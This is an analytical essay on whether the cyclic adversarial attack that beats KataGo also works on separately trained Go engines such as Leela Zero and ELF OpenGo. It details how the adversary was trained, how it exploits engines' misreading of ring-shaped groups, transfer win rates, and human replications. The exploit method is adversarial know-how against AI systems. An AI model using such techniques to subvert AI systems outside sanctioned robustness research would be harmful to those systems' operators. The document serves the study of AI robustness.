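# Transfer of adversarial exploits across independently trained Go engines

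## Go engines and how independently they were trained

Go is a board game in which two players each try to surround more of the board than the other. Go engines are programs that play the game and evaluate positions, and since the late 2010s the best of them have played better than any human. Several strong engines are free to download, including KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo, the strongest of these engines. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. Its method, called the cyclic attack, is to draw KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole group.

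The attack also works against engines that other groups trained separately, though far less often if the adversary is unchanged. If a blind spot (a class of positions that an engine systematically misjudges) were an accident of one training run, engines with nothing in common should have different blind spots. So either these engines have a lot in common, or any engine that learns Go the way they did is prone to the same mistake. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of the game, and more of how the engines were trained and what each group borrowed from the others.

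### The game

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, 19 by 19 on a full-sized board. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the group and takes it off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Facebook's engine, described in *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), uses Chinese rules, under which players score one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White gets a bonus for moving second, usually 7.5 points.

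Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups will survive. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group but cannot fill either one first, because a stone placed there would have no liberties and would capture nothing. A group that cannot make two eyes is normally dead. Players often leave dead stones on the board until the end of the game, since the stones cannot escape. Sometimes two opposing groups trap each other and neither has two eyes, in which case the player who fills the other group's liberties first survives.

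A cyclic group is one whose stones form a closed loop. For example, on a nine-by-nine board with columns lettered from A and rows numbered from 1, White could hold the sixteen points along the edge of the square from C3 to G7. Black holds eight of the nine points inside this ring, all but the centre, E5, and nineteen of the twenty points that touch it from outside. White's ring then has one liberty, the gap outside, and Black's inner stones have one, the centre. If Black moves next, a stone in the gap captures all sixteen white stones, but if White does, a stone at E5 captures the eight black stones and the ring escapes.

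Anyone who can count liberties can read that position. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) remark in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that amateurs easily learn to recognise cyclic shapes and that novices can be told how to defend against the attack. In the games KataGo loses, the ring is much larger, the adversary has a group inside it and more stones closing in from outside, and KataGo does not respond to the danger in time.

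Computer games often follow the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while hopeless stones remained in KataGo's territory, which kept that territory from counting. They blocked this exploit with a hard-coded rule about passing, trained again, and got the cyclic attack. The cyclic attack does not depend on scoring conventions, because it captures a ring of stones and removes them from the board.

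### How an engine learns Go from itself

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. It had learned partly from 30 million positions from human expert games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Its successor AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and AlphaZero simplified the procedure and extended it to chess and shogi. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), attempts to rebuild the original AlphaGo failed, partly because master games were hard to get in bulk, and groups outside DeepMind began pooling computers as soon as self-play made such a collection unnecessary. These outside groups all worked from the same few papers.

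The core of such an engine is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a board position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each of the 362 possible moves, counting the pass. The value estimates the chance of winning. The network computes both without looking ahead, and an engine can play on the policy alone by choosing the move with the highest probability.

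Normally it searches first. The search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and each such step is a visit (ELF OpenGo's developers call it a rollout). Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree, choosing at every branch the move *c* with the highest score under a formula that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for KataGo as:

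$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, *P(c)* is the policy's probability for the move, and *N(c)* is its number of visits. The sum is over all moves available at that branch. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages above it. After a set number of visits, the engine plays the most-visited move.

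Suppose a position has had 100 visits, and 90 of them went to a move with probability 0.60 and an average value of 0.55. The formula gives that move a score of 0.55 + 1.1 × 0.60 × 10/91, or about 0.62. A second move with no visits, a provisional value of 0.50 and a probability of only 0.01 scores 0.50 + 1.1 × 0.01 × 10, or 0.61, so the search does not visit it next. With a probability of 0.05, it would have scored 1.05 and received the next visit. More visits make an engine stronger, but the network's outputs determine where those visits go, and the network also evaluates the position at the end of each line. The search therefore cannot correct the network's mistake unless it reaches a position that the network judges correctly.

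AlphaZero-style training uses the search to improve the network, and then the better network to improve the search:

1. The current network, with search, plays games against itself. For every position the program stores the distribution of visits over the moves, π, and once the game is over, the result, *z*.
2. A training program draws positions at random from a store of recent games (500,000 of them for ELF OpenGo) and adjusts the weights so that the policy comes closer to π and the value closer to *z*.
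3. The adjusted network takes over the playing. AlphaGo Zero required it first to win 55 per cent of 400 test games, KataGo requires half of 200, and AlphaZero did away with the test.

Tian and colleagues write the quantity that the second step makes small as

$$J(\theta) = |V(s;\theta) - z|^2 - \pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where θ stands for the weights. The first term punishes a wrong forecast of the result. The second punishes a policy **p** that differs from what the search preferred, and the third merely keeps the weights from growing large. At the start the weights are random and so is the play. ELF OpenGo went through about 20 million games from that point, and KataGo's main run of 2019 through 4.2 million.

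The value output therefore learns about the kinds of positions that arise when the engine plays itself. Random noise in the choice of moves widens the range a little. But if neither side in self-play builds large rings and attacks them, no game result contradicts a wrong evaluation of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues built an engine on a transformer, a different kind of network, and found that it is also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. They name self-play as the likely remaining cause of the weakness.

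### What "superhuman" rests on

The label "superhuman" is based on rather few games against people. Tian and colleagues matched an early version of ELF OpenGo against four Korean professionals who then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Each played five games with unlimited time, while the engine took up to 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 visits. The engine won all 20 games. Facebook (2018) had reported 14 wins and no losses when it first announced the engine. The final network is stronger than the early version by about 150 Elo points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means roughly ten wins for every loss.

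The evidence that KataGo is superhuman is indirect. In a 400-game match at 1,600 visits a move, Wu's 2019 network won 239 games against ELF OpenGo, which makes it a little stronger than an engine that had beaten all its human opponents. KataGo's next run ended more than 700 rating points higher, and the network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for longer still. They estimate that at 4,096 visits this network is much stronger than the best human players. Their paper is inconsistent about its strength without search, describing it as competitive with top professionals in one passage and as level with a top-100 European player, a much lower standard, in another. Tseng and colleagues, working with later KataGo networks, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. Leela Zero was far weaker than ELF OpenGo in the spring of 2018, when it lost to ELF OpenGo by 980 games to 18,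 but the last Leela Zero networks in Wu's tests were much stronger than ELF OpenGo.

I see no reason to doubt the conclusion from this evidence, as long as one remembers what kind of conclusion it is.

Elo ratings summarise results against ordinary opponents, and an engine can win nearly all of those games and still badly misjudge some positions. According to KataGo's run history, its ratings come mostly from games against earlier KataGo networks and may not carry over exactly to other engines. A single rating scale cannot place the adversary consistently, because it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs. Even in the twenty games against the Korean professionals, ELF OpenGo's estimate of its own chances sometimes dropped suddenly when the professionals found real weaknesses, though they then failed to hold the advantage.

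### Four kinds of transfer

While training the adversary, Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but they could not read its weights. In a transfer test, the adversary plays an engine that was not available during that training. The transfer is zero-shot if the adversary gets no further training before it plays the new engine. This is the most demanding test because the adversary chooses its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and another engine will often reply differently.

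In fine-tuned transfer, researchers continue training the adversary against the new engine. A win then shows that the new engine has a weakness close to the old strategy, but the extra training also contributes, sometimes a great deal. Tseng and colleagues further trained an adversary that could no longer win a single game against a hardened version of KataGo. It then won most of its games again with only a slight variation of the same plan.

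A human player can also use the attack against another engine. Someone who understands the idea needs no network and can adapt to unexpected replies, so this tests whether the engine is vulnerable to the general idea or only to one exact sequence of moves. The remaining kind of test uses no attacker and compares two engines' value outputs for the same position with the true outcome. If both engines evaluate a doomed ring as safe, they make the same error, whether or not anyone could have steered both into that position during a game.

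The cyclic attack works only if a ring forms and the engine misreads it. A low win rate for an unchanged adversary therefore does not by itself show whether the new engine reads rings correctly or only departed, before a ring was complete, from the moves the adversary relies on.

### Who built what

Seven engines appear in discussions of the attack or related attacks. All the open ones use convolutional networks, which process the board in small windows, typically three points by three, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. A "block" is a pair of these layers.

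| Engine | Builder | Code lineage | Network | Source of training games | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | David J. Wu; volunteers since 2020 | Own program, with ideas from Leela Zero and SAI | Convolutional, with board-wide pooling, extra outputs and hand-made inputs | Own self-play; since 2020 some games start from outside positions | Yes |
| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | Rebuilt from the AlphaGo Zero paper | Convolutional, up to 40 blocks | Own self-play, plus games by ELF OpenGo's networks | Yes |
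| ELF OpenGo | Facebook AI Research | Rebuilt from the AlphaZero papers on Facebook's ELF framework | Convolutional, 20 blocks | Own self-play | Yes |
| MiniGo | Tom Madams, Andrew Jackson and others | Separate rebuild of the same method | Convolutional | Own self-play | Yes |
| SAI | CuriosAI, on University of Chieti-Pescara computers | Fork of Leela Zero 0.17 | Leela Zero's, adapted to any komi (White's bonus) | Own self-play | Yes |
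| FineArt | Tencent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Golaxy | A Chinese research group | Unknown | Unknown; appears to predict scores | Unknown | No |

Tencent also released PhoenixGo, which *Learning to Play* (2026) lists with ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero among the rebuilds of DeepMind's work. PhoenixGo comes with a trained network that anyone can inspect. FineArt's design can't be inferred from it, because no published source establishes that the two engines share more than an owner.

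### Five senses of independence

"Independently trained" usually means that each network began from its own random weights and learned from its own games. A network can meet the first condition without meeting the second. During KataGo's 2019 run, Wu trained small networks and their larger successors side by side on the same games. The networks had separate weights, but any kind of position missing from those games would have been missing from the training of all of them.

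Code, network design and training method can also vary separately. Engines that share code can share its bugs. Wu notes that the first 10 to 15 per cent of Leela Zero's run contained bugs that slowed its learning. Engines that share a network design can have difficulty representing the same patterns. A shared training method can leave the same positions out of every project's games, even when no two projects share a game.

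Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are the pair whose training data need checking for overlap, because Leela Zero appears to have trained partly on ELF's games. Wu reports in footnotes that Leela Zero generated games with ELF's prototype networks and at various points used data from stronger ELF networks, "likely causing it to learn faster than it would unaided". A user in the *Leela Zero progress thread* on the Online-Go forum counted more than 200,000 such games and recalled that the main developer had set a limit of 250,000 over the life of the project. The network trained on a store of recent games twice that size, so at the limit, up to half of its training games at the time could have come from ELF. Leela Zero's README does not mention games from ELF; it describes training games that volunteers' computers play and upload to a central server.

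The influence could have continued after those games dropped out of the store. Another post in the *Leela Zero progress thread* describes a 40-block network trained on both ELF and Leela games, with a plan to add its games to the training data for Leela Zero's main series. The numbers in these forum reports deserve some caution, but Wu, writing from outside the project, confirms the main point. As far as the record shows, ELF did not borrow from Leela Zero. Tian and colleagues started ELF OpenGo's final run from random weights, and Facebook (2019) describes the engine as learning from the results of games against itself.

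The two engines are also similar in design. Wu found that ELF's networks could run inside Leela Zero's program, and the hobbyists Vargo and And ran them that way in *LZ's progression*. They matched ELF's second network against Leela Zero's own, with ELF winning one match 19 games to 18, and also included converted MiniGo networks. In such matches, both sides use the same search code and only the weights differ.

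CuriosAI's README describes SAI as a fork of Leela Zero 0.17 that supports any komi and has optional extra inputs for ladders. A ladder is a chase in which every attacking move threatens to capture the fleeing stones, and a single stone far across the board can decide the outcome. SAI has its own server, where it plays against itself and earlier versions of itself. The README does not state whether training began from Leela Zero's weights, but it probably did not, since the README warns that full-board play would be "quite weak for many months".

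Ladders were already a common weakness before the cyclic attack was discovered. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo learned them slowly and never fully mastered them. Wu gave KataGo inputs that mark stones a ladder can capture, and SAI's developers added something similar. So there was already some sign that engines of this family share weaknesses, and that a hand-made input could help with a known weakness.

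KataGo was trained more independently than Leela Zero, though not entirely so. Wu started from random play and used no outside games, but he borrowed ideas from other engines. These included Leela Zero's staged network growth and its rule for valuing unvisited moves, and a small policy adjustment from SAI. KataGo's network differs more from Leela Zero's. Global pooling layers pass board-wide summaries to the rest of the network, and additional outputs predict the final score and the owner of every point. One might have expected both features to help with a shape as large as a ring.

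For its first 117 days, KataGo's third main run, in 2019 and 2020, trained on self-play games without outside data. Wu experimented with outside data in the last 40 days. The release note for KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* puts human and other external data at 5 to 10 per cent, used as starting positions or as hints to examine certain moves more deeply. KataGo still played out every game itself. The note does not identify the "other" data, so it may include a few positions from rival engines, but using those would be very different from training on a rival's games. The public run that began in November 2020 continues from this one.

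KataGo's training has changed over time, so a network's date matters and results from the 2022 networks may not hold for current ones. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, has started from hand-written cyclic positions, which exposes newer networks to the attack during training. According to an April 2026 announcement on KataGo's training site, a network from an outside contributor and the company ZhiziGo, trained partly on additional data, would start producing games for the run.

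Among engines with a documented history, KataGo and ELF OpenGo are the most independent pair in the attack experiments. They have separate weights, games and code, and their network designs differ in part. Judging by the documentation, KataGo and MiniGo are about as independent. KataGo and Leela Zero are slightly less so, with some borrowed ideas but no known exchange of games. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are much less independent, because Leela Zero could have picked up a blind spot from ELF's games. A successful attack on both should therefore count for less than two separate confirmations. Nobody has measured how much of such a blind spot would have survived Leela Zero's later training.

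All the open engines in the table learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, so their training methods are not independent, and transfer between them cannot show that a differently trained engine would make the same mistake.

FineArt and Golaxy may have been trained independently of the open engines, or they may be close relatives of them. Tian and colleagues list both as proprietary and give no details, and Wu knew of no publication of Golaxy's methods. Outsiders do not know whether either engine learned from human games, from its own games, or from the large archives of networks and games that KataGo and ELF OpenGo have put online. If a closed engine misreads rings, it may have developed the fault in its own training or picked it up from KataGo's published games, and observers will not be able to tell which from its play.

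## An adversary trained on KataGo plays Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues took an adversary trained only against KataGo and played it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It lost about 19 of every 20 games. The adversary relies on predicting KataGo's moves to choose its own, which affects whether its few wins are evidence of a weakness the engines share.

### How the adversary learned

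The adversary was trained with the same self-play procedure as KataGo, except that its opponent in every game was KataGo. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses. The adversary trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random weights because they could not copy KataGo's and because they expected a random start to turn up weaknesses rather than just produce a stronger player. The network has 6 blocks, while the KataGo network it was meant to beat has 40. At first it lost nearly every game, but it could still learn from the losses because it has the same extra outputs as KataGo's network, and the predictions from those outputs can be checked against a lost game.

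The search needed a larger change. An ordinary engine searches as if its opponent used the engine's own policy, which would be a mistake here, since KataGo and the adversary play very differently. The adversary's search therefore handles the two sides separately. At its own turns it follows the branch with the highest score under a formula like the one KataGo uses. At KataGo's turns it runs KataGo's network and draws a move at random according to the policy output. The value of a candidate move *c* is an average over the positions *x* that the search has examined after that move:

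$$\bar V(c)=\frac{\sum_x w(x)\,V(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

The weight *w(x)* is 1 if the adversary is to move at *x* or the game has ended, and 0 if KataGo is to move. *V(x)* is the adversary's estimate of the result, or the actual result if the game has ended. KataGo's network supplies the replies, but the average excludes its value estimates.

Suppose a move sets a trap that wins if KataGo plays elsewhere and loses if KataGo defends. A search based on KataGo's best reply values this move near 0. If KataGo's policy gives the defence a probability of 5 per cent, the adversary's search values the move at about 0.95, so the adversary plays it.

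The simulated KataGo does not search, even when the real one examines thousands of positions before each move. Wang and colleagues also wrote a more faithful version that runs a full KataGo search for every simulated reply, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. They trained the adversary with the faster version and used it again, at 600 visits a move, in the transfer test.

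The adversary trained against progressively stronger opponents, because it would have learned little from playing only the strongest. It first faced an early 6-block KataGo network without search. Once it won more than half its games, training moved to a later network, and so on through ten more networks, the last of which was KataGo's strongest at the time. KataGo then searched with 2 visits a move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. In these later stages, the adversary had to win three quarters of its games before it moved on.

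The adversary learned the ring strategy partway through training. At about 220 million of 545 million steps, it was beating KataGo's final network playing without search by a different method. It got KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by many stones that were one move from capture, and KataGo then filled one of the group's last liberties. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly used rings, but it did not consistently beat KataGo with search until near 500 million. By then KataGo's fatal mistake usually came three or more moves before the capture, which makes the mistake harder for search to find.

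Training the adversary took as much computing as one V100 GPU does in about 2,223 days. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary used at most 14 per cent as much computing as its target. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo's figure at 21,681 days, which lowers the share to about 10 per cent. Much of the adversary's computing went into the last stages of training, where KataGo searched heavily in every game. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computing by the original estimate, won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

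### A win, move by move

The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team analysed one typical win in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the added rule that stops it from passing too early. The adversary played White.

The adversary made poor moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent, and a strong human player would also have had a large advantage from that position. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary stayed close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo's position in the centre is so strong that leaving moves there unanswered can seem safe.

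At move 74 the adversary began to use its "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which joined up into a closed loop. At move 189 KataGo could still have saved the loop and won by a huge margin with a simple move that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and the loop could no longer escape. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance to recover the lost points.

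In the games KataGo loses to the adversary, its estimated chance of winning tends to stay above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapse, often just one move before the capture.

### Results against KataGo

The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. It won 1,007 of 1,052, or 95.7 per cent, with the rule against early passing switched on, so the result does not depend on that rule. The adversary won 41 of 50 games when KataGo used 1 million visits and 36 of 50 when it used 10 million. A single move at 10 million visits takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

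More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but only slowly. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, found the last position in each from which it could still have won, and let it search that position with 1 billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo played the transfer test with 40,000 to 80,000 visits, so if they misread rings as badly as KataGo does, that much search would probably not prevent a loss.

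### The transfer test

ELF OpenGo played with its final network and 80,000 rollouts a move. The evidence that this is superhuman is fairly direct, because an early, weaker ELF network won 20 straight games against Korean professionals with the same number of rollouts. As Wang and colleagues note, 20 games is a small sample, and those wins alone show with 95 per cent confidence only that ELF's true win rate was above about 83 per cent.

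Leela Zero played with its final network, released in February 2021, with no time limit and up to 40,000 visits a move. The evidence for its strength is less direct than ELF's record against the professionals. At these settings, both engines won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, a level that Wang and colleagues estimate to be superhuman. That estimate starts from ELF's record, so using these wins as evidence of ELF's strength is circular, but they do connect Leela Zero to that record through KataGo.

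The adversary, trained for 545 million steps, played Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without being adjusted for either one. Wang and colleagues switched off resignation for both engines. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo.

| Engine | Search per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
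| KataGo | 1 million visits | 50 | 41 | 82% | 68.6–91.4% |
| KataGo | 10 million visits | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57.5–83.8% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 132 | 8 | 6.1% | 2.7–11.6% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 142 | 5 | 3.5% | 1.2–8.0% |

The intervals in the table are exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. For Leela Zero, the lower end is the true win rate at which the adversary would have a 2.5 per cent chance of winning eight or more of 132 games, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of winning eight or fewer. The method treats the games as independent, which may be optimistic when the same two programs play each other repeatedly. If many games followed similar lines, the true uncertainty is larger.

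The intervals for Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo overlap too much to tell which engine is more vulnerable. Both are far below the intervals for KataGo, even at 10 million visits. The unchanged adversary therefore certainly does much worse against the new engines, but the reason is hard to determine.

### Why the win rate understates the weakness

Throughout the transfer test, the adversary's search still simulated KataGo instead of the engine it was playing. In the earlier example, KataGo's policy assigned a probability of 5 per cent to the defence against a trap. If ELF OpenGo would defend half the time in the same position, the trap is worth about 0.5, but the adversary still values it at 0.95. Roughly half of the adversary's 600 visits go to predicting KataGo's replies. In the game described above, the adversary needed about 170 moves to prepare the capture, so there were many chances for an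 unexpected reply to spoil the plan.

The adversary lost some games because of prediction errors even against KataGo, where the only mismatch is that the simulated KataGo does not search and the real one does. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that it lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the stones. Some of these failures happened because the simulation predicted that KataGo would not defend, so delaying the capture looked safe. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, mostly with moves that would have been natural even if it had not detected the danger.

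In a second analysis, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of predicting KataGo's moves more accurately. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, but in five of those losses it had held a winning position at some point. Wang and colleagues returned to the last winning position in each of the five games and used the more faithful search, in which the simulated KataGo also searches. The adversary found a correct move in all five. The simulated KataGo needed only 10 visits in two of the positions and 100,000 in the hardest. The adversary had no comparable way to predict the moves of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

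The adversary's play is also tuned to particular networks. After KataGo's developer added ring positions to the training games, Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against one of the resulting networks, which had 60 blocks. It won 47 per cent of its games against that network at 4,096 visits, but only 12.75 per cent against an 18-block KataGo network that had the same number of visits and had learned from the same pool of games. The extra training also lowered the adversary's win rate against its original target from 97.3 to 55.8 per cent.

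An adversary can therefore lose most of its effectiveness even against other KataGo networks, although part of the gap between the two newer networks may come from real differences in how well they read rings.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may likewise evaluate some rings correctly, or their style may produce fewer rings. Wang and colleagues raise the second possibility when they discuss why more search helps KataGo. They compare it to someone who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, however badly they identify them. Checking how the engines evaluate ring positions can distinguish between these explanations. The win rates of 3.5 and 6.1 per cent are best treated as a rough minimum for the shared weakness.

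### The dispute over low win rates

The unchanged adversary wins too rarely to be much of a practical threat to the other engines, and beating ELF OpenGo reliably would take a stronger one. A critic could go further and argue that the cyclic attack is a fault in KataGo, and that the other engines merely lose an occasional game, as any engine might.

Superhuman engines do not ordinarily lose even occasional games to a player as weak as this adversary. Wang and colleagues ran it for a month on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. (Kyu ranks count down from about 30 for beginners to 1, and the stronger dan ranks come above them.) One member of the team, himself a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White.

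The games against humans are a fair comparison because the adversary predicted its opponents' moves equally poorly in them. It simulated the humans as KataGo without search, just as it simulated Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo as KataGo. It lost to beginners but sometimes beat engines that top professionals almost never beat.

Elo ratings give a rough idea of how unlikely this would be for an ordinary weak player. If one player is rated *D* points below another, the weaker player's expected share of wins is

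$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

GnuGo, an older Go program, ranks at 10 or 11 kyu on the same server, well above the adversary. In ratings that Wang and colleagues collected, it is 2,099 points below a replica of AlphaZero with 800 visits, which they place between the level of the top 300 human players and slightly superhuman. By the Elo formula, GnuGo would win about one in 177,000 games against that replica. Elo predictions are unreliable over such a wide gap, but even if this one were a thousand times too low, GnuGo would win only one or two of 274 games. The adversary won 13 of its 274 games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo combined.

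Run in the other direction, the formula gives the strength that an ordinary player would need to match the adversary's results:

$$D=400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For 5 wins in 142 games, *D* is about 575. The top human player was rated 3,845 when Wang and colleagues made their estimates. Someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against that player would be rated about 3,270, which is between the top 100 and the top 300 in the world by the paper's comparisons. The Leela Zero result corresponds to about 3,370. Even the lower ends of the two intervals, about 3,070 and 3,220, are professional level.

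These figures are conservative because they are calculated as if the engines were no stronger than the best human. Wang and colleagues estimate that ELF OpenGo's rating at these settings is at least 4,395. A player who won 3.5 per cent of games against it would be rated at about 3,820, almost level with the top human. The adversary is not that strong, which suggests that its wins depend on a particular mistake by its opponents.

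It is still unclear whether that mistake was the misreading of rings. *Transfer*, a page on the project's website, publishes records of games against both engines and attributes the adversary's success to a weakness that several Go programs share. The records include two wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. A full board has 361 points and White's bonus was 6.5, so these are exactly the scores that result when the winner owns every point. The scores don't prove that a ring was captured first, but they rule out the earlier trick of getting an engine to pass too soon, which would have left Leela Zero's stones on the board and in the count. A crash or a forfeit would not normally produce such scores either. The team chose the records to show wins, so these two games are not a random sample, but the adversary won only eight games against Leela Zero in all.

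Together, these replies make it hard to dismiss the result as bad luck for strong engines, but they do not show that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are as vulnerable as KataGo.

### Missing controls

A useful control would have been an ordinary player about as weak as the adversary, playing the same number of games against the same engines. If it also won 3 or 4 per cent of them, the engines' losses would be due to the match set-up rather than to how they read rings. The GnuGo calculation makes this unlikely, but the games would have tested it directly.

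Very weak play can sometimes beat a Go network. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple programs, including one that plays random legal moves, and ran them against KataGo. An earlier KataGo network without search lost every game to the random player. The simple programs stopped working well once KataGo used even 4 visits per move, so they would probably fail against engines that use tens of thousands. The team did not test them on Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

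A more informative control would be to train an adversary against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo from the start, or at least to train an existing one further against them. Its search would then simulate the opponent it was playing, and its moves would be adapted to that opponent's replies. If it won most of its games by capturing rings, the low win rates in the transfer test would clearly reflect a poor fit between the adversary and its new opponents. If it failed after a similar amount of training, or won in some other way, there would be much less reason to think the engines share a weakness. Wang and colleagues say their method should in principle work with any AlphaZero-style engine, but they trained adversaries only against KataGo.

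There is some evidence that training an adversary directly against its target also works on engines other than KataGo. Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to train an adversary against the AlphaZero replica. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90 per cent of its games when the replica did not search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 visits. This shows that another engine of the same type was vulnerable, but not that it had trouble with rings.

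Tseng and colleagues tested the same KataGo-trained adversary against a different engine, a transformer they had trained separately. It won 2.5 per cent of its games when the transformer used 512 visits a move, similar to its result against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, it won 78 per cent using a variant of the cyclic attack, even though the engine now searched 65,536 visits a move. The extra training took about 400 V100 GPU-days, less than a fifth of what the original adversary had needed. They did not attack Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, so neither paper shows how much further training would raise the win rate against those two engines. Human players have since beaten both with the cyclic attack, without an adversary's help.

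## People carry out the attack by hand against other engines

The best documented of these players is Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team. He learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records, then played it without a program suggesting moves. An essay on the attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, puts him at about 6-dan amateur when he was active, which it compares to an international master in chess. A player of that strength would normally have no chance against a top engine.

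FAR AI, the research organisation that employed several of the paper's authors, published his results in *Human games*, and Wang and colleagues report a few more. The intervals below use the same exact binomial method as those for the adversary.

| Opponent | Search per move | Pelrine's result | 95% interval | Trained separately from KataGo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | One win; number of attempts not stated | – | Yes |
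| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 | 29.9–92.5% | Yes |
| KataGo, a newer network | 100,000 visits | One win; number of attempts not stated | – | No |
| JBXKata005 | Not stated | 14 wins in 15 | 68.1–99.8% | No |
| JBXKata005 with 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | Not stated | Won at every handicap | – | No |

Of the games in the table, only those against Leela Zero are transfer between separately trained engines. (Pelrine also beat the transformer engine that Tseng and colleagues trained.) JBXKata005, ranked 9 dan, was the strongest bot available to play on the KGS server at the time. Its operator had no connection to the team, but the bot was a custom version of KataGo. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* reports the 14 wins as wins over KataGo, which is fair. These wins show that a person can carry out the adversary's plan and that it works under someone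 else's settings, but not that an engine with a different training history has the same weakness.

The same goes for the handicap games, although they are the most striking. In the nine-stone game, the bot had nine stones on the board before Pelrine made his first move. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. Midway through the game, Pelrine's encirclement had so many defects that the bot could easily have made its stones safe or captured key white ones, but it did neither. KataGo's misreading of rings can evidently outweigh a nine-stone advantage, but the game doesn't show how much the mistake hurts other engines.

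JBXKata005 won only one of its 15 even games against Pelrine. He captured the ring in that game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine's win count therefore slightly understates how often the attack succeeded.

### The game against Leela Zero

Wang and colleagues show four positions from the win at 100,000 visits, in which Pelrine played White. By move 61 he had placed a small group near the top of the board, to the right of the middle. This inner group was bait, because Leela Zero would have to surround it to contain it, and the surrounding stones would form the ring.

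By move 95 the ring had formed. Pelrine could have connected his own stones safely, but he played a more ambitious move that began to surround the ring from outside. By move 156 he had encircled it, though Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it. Leela Zero did not detect the danger in time. By move 199 Pelrine had captured the ring, and Leela Zero resigned.

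At the same time, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This part of the plan failed in his loss to JBXKata005.

The position at move 156 is the most useful evidence in the game because Leela Zero could still have saved its large group and did not. It was searching 100,000 visits a move, two and a half times what it was allowed in its games against the adversary. If its opponent had left it no way out, the loss would be weak evidence about how it reads rings.

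### Could a strong amateur have won anyway?

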